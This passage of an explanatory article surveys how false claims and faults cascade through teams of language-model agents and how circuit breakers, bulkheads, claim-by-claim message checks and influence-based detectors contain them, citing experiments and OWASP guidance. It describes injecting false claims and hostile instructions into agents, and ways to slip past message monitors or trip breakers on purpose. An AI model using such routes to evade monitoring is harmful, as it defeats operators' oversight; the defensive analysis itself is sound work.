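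*S-Bus* (2026), a system that coordinates data shared by several agents, illustrates the second requirement. Its leader records what each agent has read so that it can reject work based on outdated data. The original design kept this record only on the leader, so if the leader crashed, its successor started with an empty record and could not tell which work was outdated. The revised design copies every entry to all the machines in the background. The test stopped the leader after an agent had read some data, changed the data, and then had the agent submit its outdated work to the new leader.

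A standby hub helps little when the main hub makes a mistake, because a crash signals the need to switch but a bad plan often does not. *OrchestraBench* (2026) notes that when an orchestrator sends a task to the wrong agent, the team can still return a plausible answer. *Recognize Your Orchestrator* attributes most of the failures it traced to a similar kind of error, in which orchestrators lose oversight of a long plan.

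Even if the standby did take over, it might repeat the mistake. The European Space Agency's *Ariane 501 Presentation of Inquiry Board report* (1996) attributes the loss of the first Ariane 5 rocket to the failure of both its inertial reference systems, which measure a rocket's position and movement. One was a standby for the other, and they had identical hardware and software. Both failed because a value related to the rocket's horizontal speed exceeded a limit in the software. The standby failed first, and the active system failed about a twentieth of a second later.

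Two orchestrators that run the same model and read the same reports are in a similar position. *Preference Optimization Drives Monoculture in LLM Prediction Markets* (Begin, Gho and colleagues, 2026) reports that the errors of small open models on two-choice questions had an average correlation of 0.68 between runs of the same model and 0.40 between different models. Suppose two orchestrators each make the wrong yes-or-no decision in 5% of tasks, and the system compares their decisions.

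| The second orchestrator's errors | Correlation | Both wrong | Share of the first one's errors that the comparison reveals |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independent | 0 | 0.25% | 95% |
| From a different model | 0.40 | 2.2% | 57% |
| From the same model | 0.68 | 3.5% | 30% |

The percentages are illustrative, because Begin and colleagues used questions about common misconceptions, which the models got wrong much more than 5% of the time. A comparison also shows only that one of the two is wrong, and finding out which requires a third opinion or a check against the source.

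More copies of the same model add little. In the same study, ten agents running on one model had the forecasting power of about 1.4 independent ones, and forty did no better than five. Giving ten agents different roles, such as sceptic or domain expert, lowered the correlation between them from 0.60 to 0.44 without reducing accuracy. Begin and colleagues trace much of the correlation to preference optimisation, a training stage that steers a model towards the answers people prefer. In one family of models with 8 billion parameters, the correlation rose from 0.56 before this stage to 0.80 after it.

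Buying the second model from another company is also a weak guarantee of independent errors, since *The Oracle's Fingerprint* found that the errors of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini were correlated. *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (2026) concludes that counting providers can overstate a system's diversity, and that an audit should measure how similarly the models behave.

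Letting the workers vote on the orchestrator's plan does not fully solve the problem either. According to *Byzantine-Robust Decentralized Coordination of LLM Agents* (2025), a majority voting on a single leader's proposal can approve a poor answer because the vote never compares that proposal with the other agents' answers.

### Enough links to be right, few enough to stop an error

Removing links slows the spread of errors but leaves each agent with fewer answers to compare. Niu and colleagues ask when a network can limit that spread and still give agents enough answers. In their model, each agent takes a majority vote of its own answer and those of its d neighbours, breaking ties at random. The answers are independent, and each has the same chance of being right. If that chance is 65%, the vote's accuracy rises slowly as d increases.

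| Neighbours | Accuracy of the majority vote |
|---|---|
| 0 | 65% |
| 2 | 72% |
| 4 | 76% |
| 8 | 83% |
| 14 | 89% |
| 16 | 90% |
| 31 | 96% |

In a network of 32 agents, a target of 90% therefore requires every agent to have at least 16 neighbours. Having 15 neighbours is no better than having 14, because the sixteenth vote can only create or break a tie.

Containing errors limits how many neighbours each agent can have. If every agent has k neighbours, ρ(A) equals k, and an error grows unless qτk is below 1. Niu and colleagues set τ to 0.12 and tried three values of q.

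| Chance q that an exposure creates a new source | Neighbours allowed by the limit on spread | Numbers of neighbours that meet both requirements |
|---|---|---|
| 1/6 | up to 31 (everyone) | 16 to 31 |
| 1/3 | up to 24 | 16 to 24 |
| 2/3 | up to 12 | none |

No layout meets both requirements once q exceeds about 0.52, so the designer has to make the agents more accurate or more critical instead of adding or removing links. Niu and colleagues also prove that, for a given minimum number of neighbours, spread is lowest when every agent has exactly that number. Hubs therefore worsen the conflict between the two requirements if every agent must be accurate.

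But a team with an orchestrator needs only one accurate final answer. Suppose 31 workers all answer the same question and report to one orchestrator. The orchestrator compares 32 answers and reaches 96% accuracy, while the spectral radius of the star is only 5.6. Even with a q of 2/3, the growth factor is 0.45, well below 1. The star avoids the conflict by giving up accuracy in the workers, and it relies entirely on the orchestrator. A false claim that starts at the orchestrator would still mislead about 2.5 workers on average. The design is also expensive, since 31 agents do the same work.

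The limit on spread is less sharp than the table suggests. In simulations, Niu and colleagues counted an outbreak when at least seven of the 32 agents had repeated the false claim. When q was 1/3, outbreaks occurred in 4.6% of runs with 16 neighbours per agent and in 19.6% with 30. When q was 2/3, outbreaks occurred in 26.6% of runs even with 16 neighbours.

The lower limit assumes that agents answer independently, but agents running on similar models do not. If the errors of any two voters have a correlation of 0.68, even an unlimited number of voters is equivalent to only about 1.5 independent ones. Adding links might then never achieve the 90% target, and each new link would still carry errors.

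### When more links do not increase the spread

The upper limit disappears if each sender divides a fixed total influence among its neighbours, because early growth then does not depend on the layout. In Niu and colleagues' example, each faulty agent has a total exposure of 1.8, so the growth factor is 1.8q. If q is 2/3, the growth factor is 1.2, and an error can grow as easily in a sparse network as in a dense one.

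Under this assumption, a designer could add links to meet the accuracy target without making early growth more likely. The layout still affects how far an error eventually spreads. In the simulations with q = 2/3, the share of runs with an outbreak ranged from 16% to 28% as the number of neighbours changed, although the growth factor stayed at 1.2.

The right assumption depends on how agents communicate. An agent's influence on each reader stays the same however many readers there are if it posts one message that everyone reads in full, but not if it has to divide a limited number of messages among them. Xie and colleagues' fitted rates fell as agents read more messages, but less than proportionally, which suggests that adding links usually increases exposure by less than the number of links implies.

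### Experiments with sparser teams

The earlier test by Niu and colleagues with six grok-4.3 agents fit the assumption that every link carries a fixed exposure. The average number of neighbours misled in the first step rose from 0.667 when each agent had two neighbours to 1.667 when each had five. Each agent had a private source that pointed to the correct answer.

These figures follow almost entirely from the design. The instructions gave each agent the reliability of its own source, from 74% to 90%, and listed the false report as 80% reliable. The two agents with sources below 80% always accepted the false answer, the three with sources above 80% always rejected it, and the one with a source at 80% said it was unsure. If one of the two weaker agents starts the error, only the other can be misled. Otherwise both can. With everyone linked, the average is therefore (2 × 1 + 4 × 2)/6, or 1.667,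 which is the measured value. The experiment shows that the model can follow a rule, and that more links then expose more agents. It did not measure the benefit of comparing answers.

Shen, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding the Information Propagation Effects of Communication Topologies in LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems*, measured how removing links affects the spread of both errors and corrections. They linked each of six GPT-3.5 agents to all the others, then removed links at random until only a chain remained. The agents answered questions from MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge. On 500 questions that the team had answered correctly, the researchers forced one agent to give a wrong answer and recorded how often the team's answer became wrong. On 500 that the team had answered incorrectly, they gave one agent the right answer and recorded how often the team corrected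 itself.

Errors had up to 19% less effect in the chain than in the fully connected team, while correct answers had 10.5% more effect in the fully connected team than in the chain. Accuracy was highest with a moderate number of links. Shen and colleagues conclude that accurate agents should have many links and error-prone agents few. This design deliberately creates hubs, and it requires knowing in advance which agents are reliable.

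They built a system, EIB-Learner, that estimates this for each question and chooses the links accordingly. In teams of four to six GPT-4o agents, it averaged 91.4% over six benchmarks, compared with 85.3% for a random layout, 84.5% for a chain and 82.2% for a fully connected team. The best earlier method for learning a layout, G-Designer, reached 90.0%, so the gain over it was small. Two other learned methods, AgentPrune and AgentDropout, beat the random layout by about three points here, though in the GPT-3.5 test they had done no better than random layouts with a moderate number of links.

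The results on robustness are harder to reconcile. In Shen and colleagues' first test, the chain limited errors best. When they put hostile instructions into one agent, however, accuracy fell by up to 11.8% in the chain and the tree, but by only 1.2% with EIB-Learner. The two tests used different models and measures, and the first gave less weight to the effects of agents with more links. Huang and colleagues also found chains the most fragile. There is some support for moderate sparsity in small teams on question-answering tasks, all with models from 2024 or earlier, but the case for removing as many links as possible is weak.

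A link may also survive after the designer removes it. Wu, Ying and colleagues (2026), in *Collective Loss of Control in LLM Agent Systems*, examined publicly available systems for testing agents and found that runs meant to be separate could sometimes exchange data over a network they shared by default. To cut a link, a designer has to block the channel itself, not just leave it out of the instructions.

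## Do circuit breakers, bulkheads and firebreaks contain failures among AI agents?

Operators also need ways to stop a fault that has already begun to spread. Software engineers use circuit breakers and bulkheads for this, and Michael Nygard's book *Release It!* (2007) made both widely known. The firebreak comes from forestry, where a strip of cleared land keeps a fire from reaching the next group of trees.

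### How the three devices work

A circuit breaker is software between a caller and the service it calls. When the breaker is "closed", calls pass through, as current does in a closed electrical circuit.

- **Closed:** Calls go through, and the breaker counts failures.
- **Open:** After too many failures, the breaker rejects every call at once. Callers stop waiting, and the service has time to recover.
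- **Half-open:** After a set time, the breaker lets a test call through. It closes if the call succeeds and opens again if it fails.

A bulkhead is a wall that divides a ship's hull, so that a leak floods only one compartment. In software, a bulkhead gives each group of callers its own servers, connections or budget. Suppose the earlier example, in which agents share a daily credit for a paid service, has ten agents and 1,000 calls. If each agent has its own budget of 100 calls, an agent stuck in a loop uses up only its own calls. But if one agent's work requires 150 calls and the others need 50 each, the first agent runs out while 450 calls go unused.

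A firebreak lets compartments communicate, but only across a gap where something checks what passes.

In the spreading model, a fault grows at first if βρ(A) > δ, and each device changes a different part of that condition. An open circuit breaker temporarily removes an agent's links from A. Checking messages lowers the adoption probability β, and resetting an agent to a clean state raises the correction rate δ.

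A bulkhead permanently deletes the links between groups. In the earlier mesh of ten agents, with a β of 0.2 and a δ of 0.5, two separate groups of five would each have a spectral radius of 4. A fault would still grow inside its group, because β times the spectral radius is 0.8, which is more than δ, but it could not reach the other five agents. In groups of three or fewer, the fault would die out.

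A firebreak is harder to judge by this condition because its purpose is to stop a fault from crossing between groups. Suppose a faulty agent has one link to an agent in another group. With the same rates, it has a 33% chance of passing the fault on before dropping it. A check that catches three errors out of four cuts this to about 10%. But the correction rates that researchers have fitted to agents are much lower than 0.5. With a correction rate δ of 0.02, the check lowers the chance only from 93% to 72%. If the agent stays faulty for five rounds, the check lowers the chance of the fault crossing in that time from 67% to 23%. A firebreak that lets some errors through therefore mainly delays the fault when agents rarely correct themselves, which may be enough for a short task.

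### A faulty agent returns no error

A circuit breaker in ordinary software can easily detect failure because a failing service returns an error code or does not answer. An agent that has adopted a false claim still answers promptly and fluently, so a breaker that counts errors would not trip. The security company Adversa AI describes the error boundaries between agents as porous because one agent's bad output becomes the next agent's input. It adds that agents can connect to new tools and peers while they run, so a breaker on the known links may miss some of the traffic.

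A breaker for agents therefore has to check the content of messages, and it will sometimes miss false messages and reject sound ones. Suppose the check catches four out of five false messages and wrongly rejects 5% of sound ones, and the breaker opens when the check rejects at least three of an agent's last 20 messages. If the check's mistakes are independent, the breaker has a 7.5% chance of cutting off a sound agent over 20 messages, and a 79% chance of cutting off an agent that errs in a fifth of its messages. Raising the threshold to five rejections lowers these chances to 0.3% and 37%.

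The half-open state also needs rethinking for agents. A service that answers a test call correctly has probably recovered, but an agent can answer a test question correctly while the false claim is still in its context or in a memory it will read later. The operator has to remove the claim from both before reconnecting the agent.

### Checking messages claim by claim

Xie and colleagues built the most thoroughly tested device of this type. Their software sits between the agents, intercepts every message and leaves the links unchanged. It works in four stages:

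1. A small language model, GPT-4o-mini, splits the message into single claims that can be checked separately.
2. A classifier compares each claim with a record of confirmed claims. It marks a claim green if the record implies it, red if the record contradicts it and yellow otherwise.
3. Depending on the mode, the software checks yellow claims against a knowledge base, with GPT-4o-mini as the judge. Strict mode checks them all. Balanced mode checks only those from agents that combine results, summarise or make decisions. Speed mode checks none, and passes them on with a tag saying that they are uncertain.
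4. If any claim is red, the software holds back the whole message and returns it to the sender with the conflicting evidence and an instruction to rewrite it.

A circuit breaker ends the exchange after a set number of failed rewrites. It removes claims that are still red, and it adds a high-risk tag to those that are still yellow before forwarding them. Only confirmed claims enter the record.

The researchers tested the software on one framework for each layout: MetaGPT for the chain, AutoGen for the mesh and LangGraph for the star. An attacker inserted one false claim, worded either plainly or in one of the two more credible ways described earlier. A team of agents counted as avoiding infection if its final product did not contain the claim, and as completing the task safely only if that product was also usable.

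| Method | Infection avoided | Tasks safely completed | Tokens per safe run | Seconds per safe run | Tokens per safe result, including failed runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Self-reflection | 32% | 32% | 12,749 | 92 | about 40,000 |
| Speed | 89% | 88% | 21,227 | 150 | about 24,000 |
| Balanced | 93% | 91% | 30,844 | 180 | about 34,000 |
| Strict | 94% | 93% | 57,610 | 218 | about 62,000 |
| AGrail | 79% | 11% | 19,902 | 99 | about 181,000 |
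| Control-flow guard | 76% | 16% | 13,323 | 65 | about 83,000 |

With self-reflection, each agent reviewed its own message before sending it. Its 32% average includes runs with the bare claim, which most teams ignored anyway. Against the two credible wordings, self-reflection avoided infection in about 6% of runs, compared with 93% for Strict mode.

Moving from Speed to Strict mode raised the share of runs that avoided infection by five percentage points and nearly tripled token use, so most of the protection came before the checks that use the most tokens. Checking the hub's claims sometimes helped much more in the star, which ran on LangGraph. When the attacker presented the claim as company policy, Balanced mode avoided infection in 86% of LangGraph runs, compared with 58% for Speed mode. The difference was at most three points in the other two frameworks. When the attacker presented the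 claim as a security fix, all three modes avoided infection in 77% of LangGraph runs, so the extra checks gained nothing. The defence protected the star least, but each layout ran on only one framework, so the software may explain the difference.

### Blocking the fault without blocking the work

AGrail and the control-flow guard stopped most infections, but they also stopped most of the work. AGrail is an existing safeguard that judges each message as a whole. In this test, it replaced an unsafe message with a placeholder, so the next agent also lost any useful content in it. The control-flow guard checks whether one agent may hand over to another. If not, it tries another permitted route. Against the credible wordings, the team produced a safe, usable result in less than 2% of tasks with either safeguard.

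Their low token use is misleading for the same reason. Xie and colleagues averaged tokens only over runs that ended safely. The last column of the table divides that average by the share of tasks completed safely. This assumes that failed runs use as many tokens as safe ones and that the operator can recognise a failure and retry. By this measure, AGrail uses more than seven times as many tokens per safe result as Speed mode.

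An ablation, in which the researchers removed one part of the defence at a time, shows which parts matter.

| Version of Strict mode | Infection avoided | Tokens | Seconds |
|---|---|---|---|
| No defence at all | 2.2% | 7,365 | 41 |
| Detection without blocking | 3.1% | 34,991 | 86 |
| Blocking without screening or verification | 14.4% | 14,708 | 52 |
| Whole messages, not split into claims | 40.0% | 11,663 | 78 |

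Detection without blocking used almost five times as many tokens as no defence and had almost no effect. The software found false claims, but the agents still received and used them. An alert is therefore nearly useless to an operator unless someone acts on it in time. The result for whole messages varied so much between runs that it is weak evidence of how much splitting them helps.

### Slower spread, not a safe network

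Fitting the spreading model to runs with and without the defence gives another view of what it does.

| Team of four | Mode | β | δ | βρ(A) − δ | Agents holding the claim at the end |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LangGraph (star) | None | 0.42 | 0.08 | 0.65 | 80% |
| LangGraph (star) | Speed | 0.07 | 0 | 0.12 | 18% |
| LangGraph (star) | Strict | 0.04 | 0 | 0.07 | 4% |
| AutoGen (mesh) | None | 0.26 | 0.10 | 0.68 | 76% |
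| AutoGen (mesh) | Speed | 0.05 | 0 | 0.15 | 17% |
| AutoGen (mesh) | Strict | 0.05 | 0 | 0.15 | 8% |

The defence cut the adoption probability by a factor of five to ten. It was also supposed to raise the correction rate, but the fitted rate fell to zero, perhaps because there were too few faulty agents to measure it well. βρ(A) − δ stayed above zero in every case, so the model still predicts that faults will spread. In the star network in Speed mode, the number of faulty agents would at first double about every six rounds, compared with under two rounds without the defence. The tasks ended before a fault could spread far. This is good evidence that the defence works on short tasks, but it does not show that it would hold over several days.

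The test conditions also favoured the defence. The researchers built the knowledge base themselves, but a company's agents may work on questions that no such reference covers. The attacker did not adapt to the defence.

The classifier that compares claims with the record is another weak point. It was right on 71% of a set of claims labelled by people. GPT-4o-mini was right on 79%, but only 44% of the claims it marked green should have been green. A larger version of the classifier was right on 83% and marked no false claim green. Judging by the percentages, the set appears to have had only 52 claims, so the differences are uncertain. The results still suggest that asking a language model whether a message looks right is a poor circuit breaker.

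### Detectors that watch the pattern of influence

Another approach is to examine how agents affect each other instead of checking each claim. G-Safeguard and BlindGuard, for example, treat the team as a graph of messages and look for agents that behave abnormally in it.

*CASPIAN* (Venkatesh, Isbarov and colleagues, 2026) covers shared memory, tools and the agents' actions as well as messages. For each pair of agents and each channel, its software estimates whether one agent's activity helps predict what the other does next, beyond what the other's own history predicts. The estimates form a matrix like A, except that it records measured influence and changes every turn.

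The software tracks the two largest singular values of this matrix, λ₁ and λ₂, which measure the strength of its two main patterns of influence. The gap between them is

g = 1 − λ₂/λ₁

In ordinary teamwork, one pattern dominates and the gap stays large. In a cascade, total influence grows while the gap shrinks, as the patterns begin to reinforce each other. When both happen together, the software starts monitoring. If a strong enough path runs through the network, it raises an alarm immediately when the pattern changes abruptly or the influence spreads over several channels. Otherwise, it waits 1/g turns, rounded up, where g is the gap, to see whether the signs persist. A gap of 0.5 means two turns and a gap of 0.2 means five.

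Venkatesh and colleagues compared detectors on 727 scenarios from the TAMAS and ACIArena benchmarks, 169 of them harmless, with agents running on GPT-5.4. The table shows the share of attacks each detector found when it falsely flagged 5% of harmless runs.

| Detector | What it examines | Attacks found, AutoGen | Found within five turns, AutoGen | Attacks found, LLM Debate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
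| Prompt Guard 2 | Single messages | 28.4% | 19.8% | 23.3% |
| Language model as judge | The last ten turns | 61.2% | 44.1% | 57.5% |
| G-Safeguard | Graph of messages | 61.6% | 48.2% | 58.2% |
| BlindGuard | Graph of messages | 64.5% | 52.1% | 61.2% |
| CASPIAN | Messages, memory, tools and actions | 86.8% | 79.2% | 84.2% |

CASPIAN was clearly the best of these, although the comparison comes from its designers. Its 5% false-alarm rate is a bigger problem in practice than it sounds. Suppose an attacker targets 10 out of 1,000 tasks. CASPIAN would find about nine of them and flag about 50 harmless ones, so roughly six out of seven alarms would be false. If every alarm opened a breaker, the operator would halt far more harmless tasks than attacked ones.

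Five turns may also be too slow for a small team, because most of its agents could adopt a false claim before the detector raises the alarm. In the undefended teams that Xie and colleagues studied, a false claim reached most of the LangGraph star by the second message and the meshes by the third, though the two studies count steps differently. A detector would have more time in a large network or a slow chain.

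A defence that watches only messages can miss attacks. When Venkatesh and colleagues restricted CASPIAN to messages, the average share of attacks it found across all the frameworks fell from 79% to 61%. The software that checks claims also watches only messages, so an agent could bypass it by writing a false figure to a shared store that other agents read directly.

Containing a cascade requires detecting that something is wrong and knowing which agent to cut off. CASPIAN correctly identified the agent where the attack began in 73% to 86% of the cascades it analysed, depending on the framework and benchmark. It was less accurate, at 65% to 73%, in identifying the agent that relayed the fault to the others, partly because a hub that relays a fault looks much like one that is merely busy. It correctly identified all three of the origin, the relay and the agent that amplified the fault in only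 33% to 51% of cases.

The experiment tested only detection and diagnosis. It did not cut off any agent and measure whether the cascade ended, and the ablation by Xie and colleagues is a reason not to assume that it would. The experiment also did not include attackers who try to evade the detector.

### OWASP's recommendations

The security organisation OWASP publishes widely used lists of common software weaknesses. In December 2025, it released a top ten for applications built on agents, which more than 100 experts helped to write (OWASP, 2025). The eighth entry, ASI08, is cascading failures. OWASP presents the list as a response to incidents, so it is based on expert judgement and experience, not controlled tests.

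Two security vendors summarise what the entry recommends. PointGuard AI's *OWASP ASI08* lists five measures:

- **Zero-trust design:** No agent gets access just because it is inside the system.
- **Isolation boundaries:** These are bulkheads in all but name.
- **Just-in-time credentials:** An agent receives access for one task, and the access then expires.
- **Circuit breakers between planner and executor:** A check separates the agent that decides from the one that acts.
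- **Tamper-evident logs:** Nobody can alter the records of what happened without leaving a trace.

Aikido also lists isolation boundaries and circuit breakers, and adds rate limits and the testing of multi-step plans before deployment.

The circuit breaker comes closest to having been tested directly among agents, in the message checks of Xie and colleagues. But those checks covered all messages and did not test the boundary between planner and executor separately. Their software also applied one part of zero trust by treating every new claim as unverified.

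The evidence for isolation is more indirect. Jing and colleagues suggest that dividing memory and privileges between agents may last longer as a defence than filtering prompts. Their example is AgentSafe, which arranges data in levels to reduce unsafe sharing between agents. They base this suggestion on a reading of the literature and did not measure how far a fault spreads with and without isolation. The Hugging Face attack showed that isolation can fail when agents' closed environments all share one software repository.

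Rate limits have a better record in conventional services. GitHub's engineers ended the login overload in August by manually reproducing a breaker's open and half-open states. This is reasonable evidence that limits would help agents that share a tool server, but a rate limit does not stop a false claim that needs only one message to spread.

Expiring credentials limit what a compromised agent can do, but they don't make other agents less likely to believe it. Logs help people find the source of a fault afterwards, and testing can find weak points before they cause failures. Neither Xie and colleagues nor Venkatesh and colleagues measured in their experiments how any of these affects the spread of a fault.

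### When the safeguard does the damage

Software that reads every message is a hub, like the inspector in the earlier experiments. If it crashes, the operator can either let messages pass unchecked, which gives an attacker a reason to crash it, or block them, which breaks every link in the network at once.

A shared checker can also make mistakes that affect every compartment. If a false claim got into its record of confirmed claims, the checker would compare later claims against it and reject correct ones that contradict it. Giving each compartment its own checker would limit this damage, but then no checker would detect contradictions between compartments.

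An attacker can also trip a breaker on purpose. In the message-layer defence, one red claim is enough to hold back a whole message, so an attacker who can slip false claims into what the orchestrator reads could delay its instructions without taking control of it. In the extreme case, AGrail's guard avoided infection in most runs with a credible false claim, but an attacker who only wanted to stop the team from working would have succeeded almost every time. In a star network, tripping the breaker this way has the same effect as a targeted attack on the hub.

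As a precaution, the breaker's response could depend on the agent's position. A low limit is acceptable for a worker. For the orchestrator, whose loss stops everything, the software could remove only the disputed claim, switch to a standby or ask a person to decide. The claim-by-claim method can remove a single claim, which is probably one reason it preserved so much more work than the guard that judged whole messages.

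Closing one path can also overload another, as when the surviving orchestrator failed after taking over the other one's workers. The same can happen if agents call a different tool server when a breaker opens. Content checks add load too, because each rejected message comes back to be checked again, and an attacker who floods the team with doubtful claims can use up the checker's capacity. A limit on rewrites, such as the one Xie and colleagues set, caps the work per message but not the number of messages. The breaker therefore needs to refuse or postpone excess work, and the remaining servers and checkers need their own limits.
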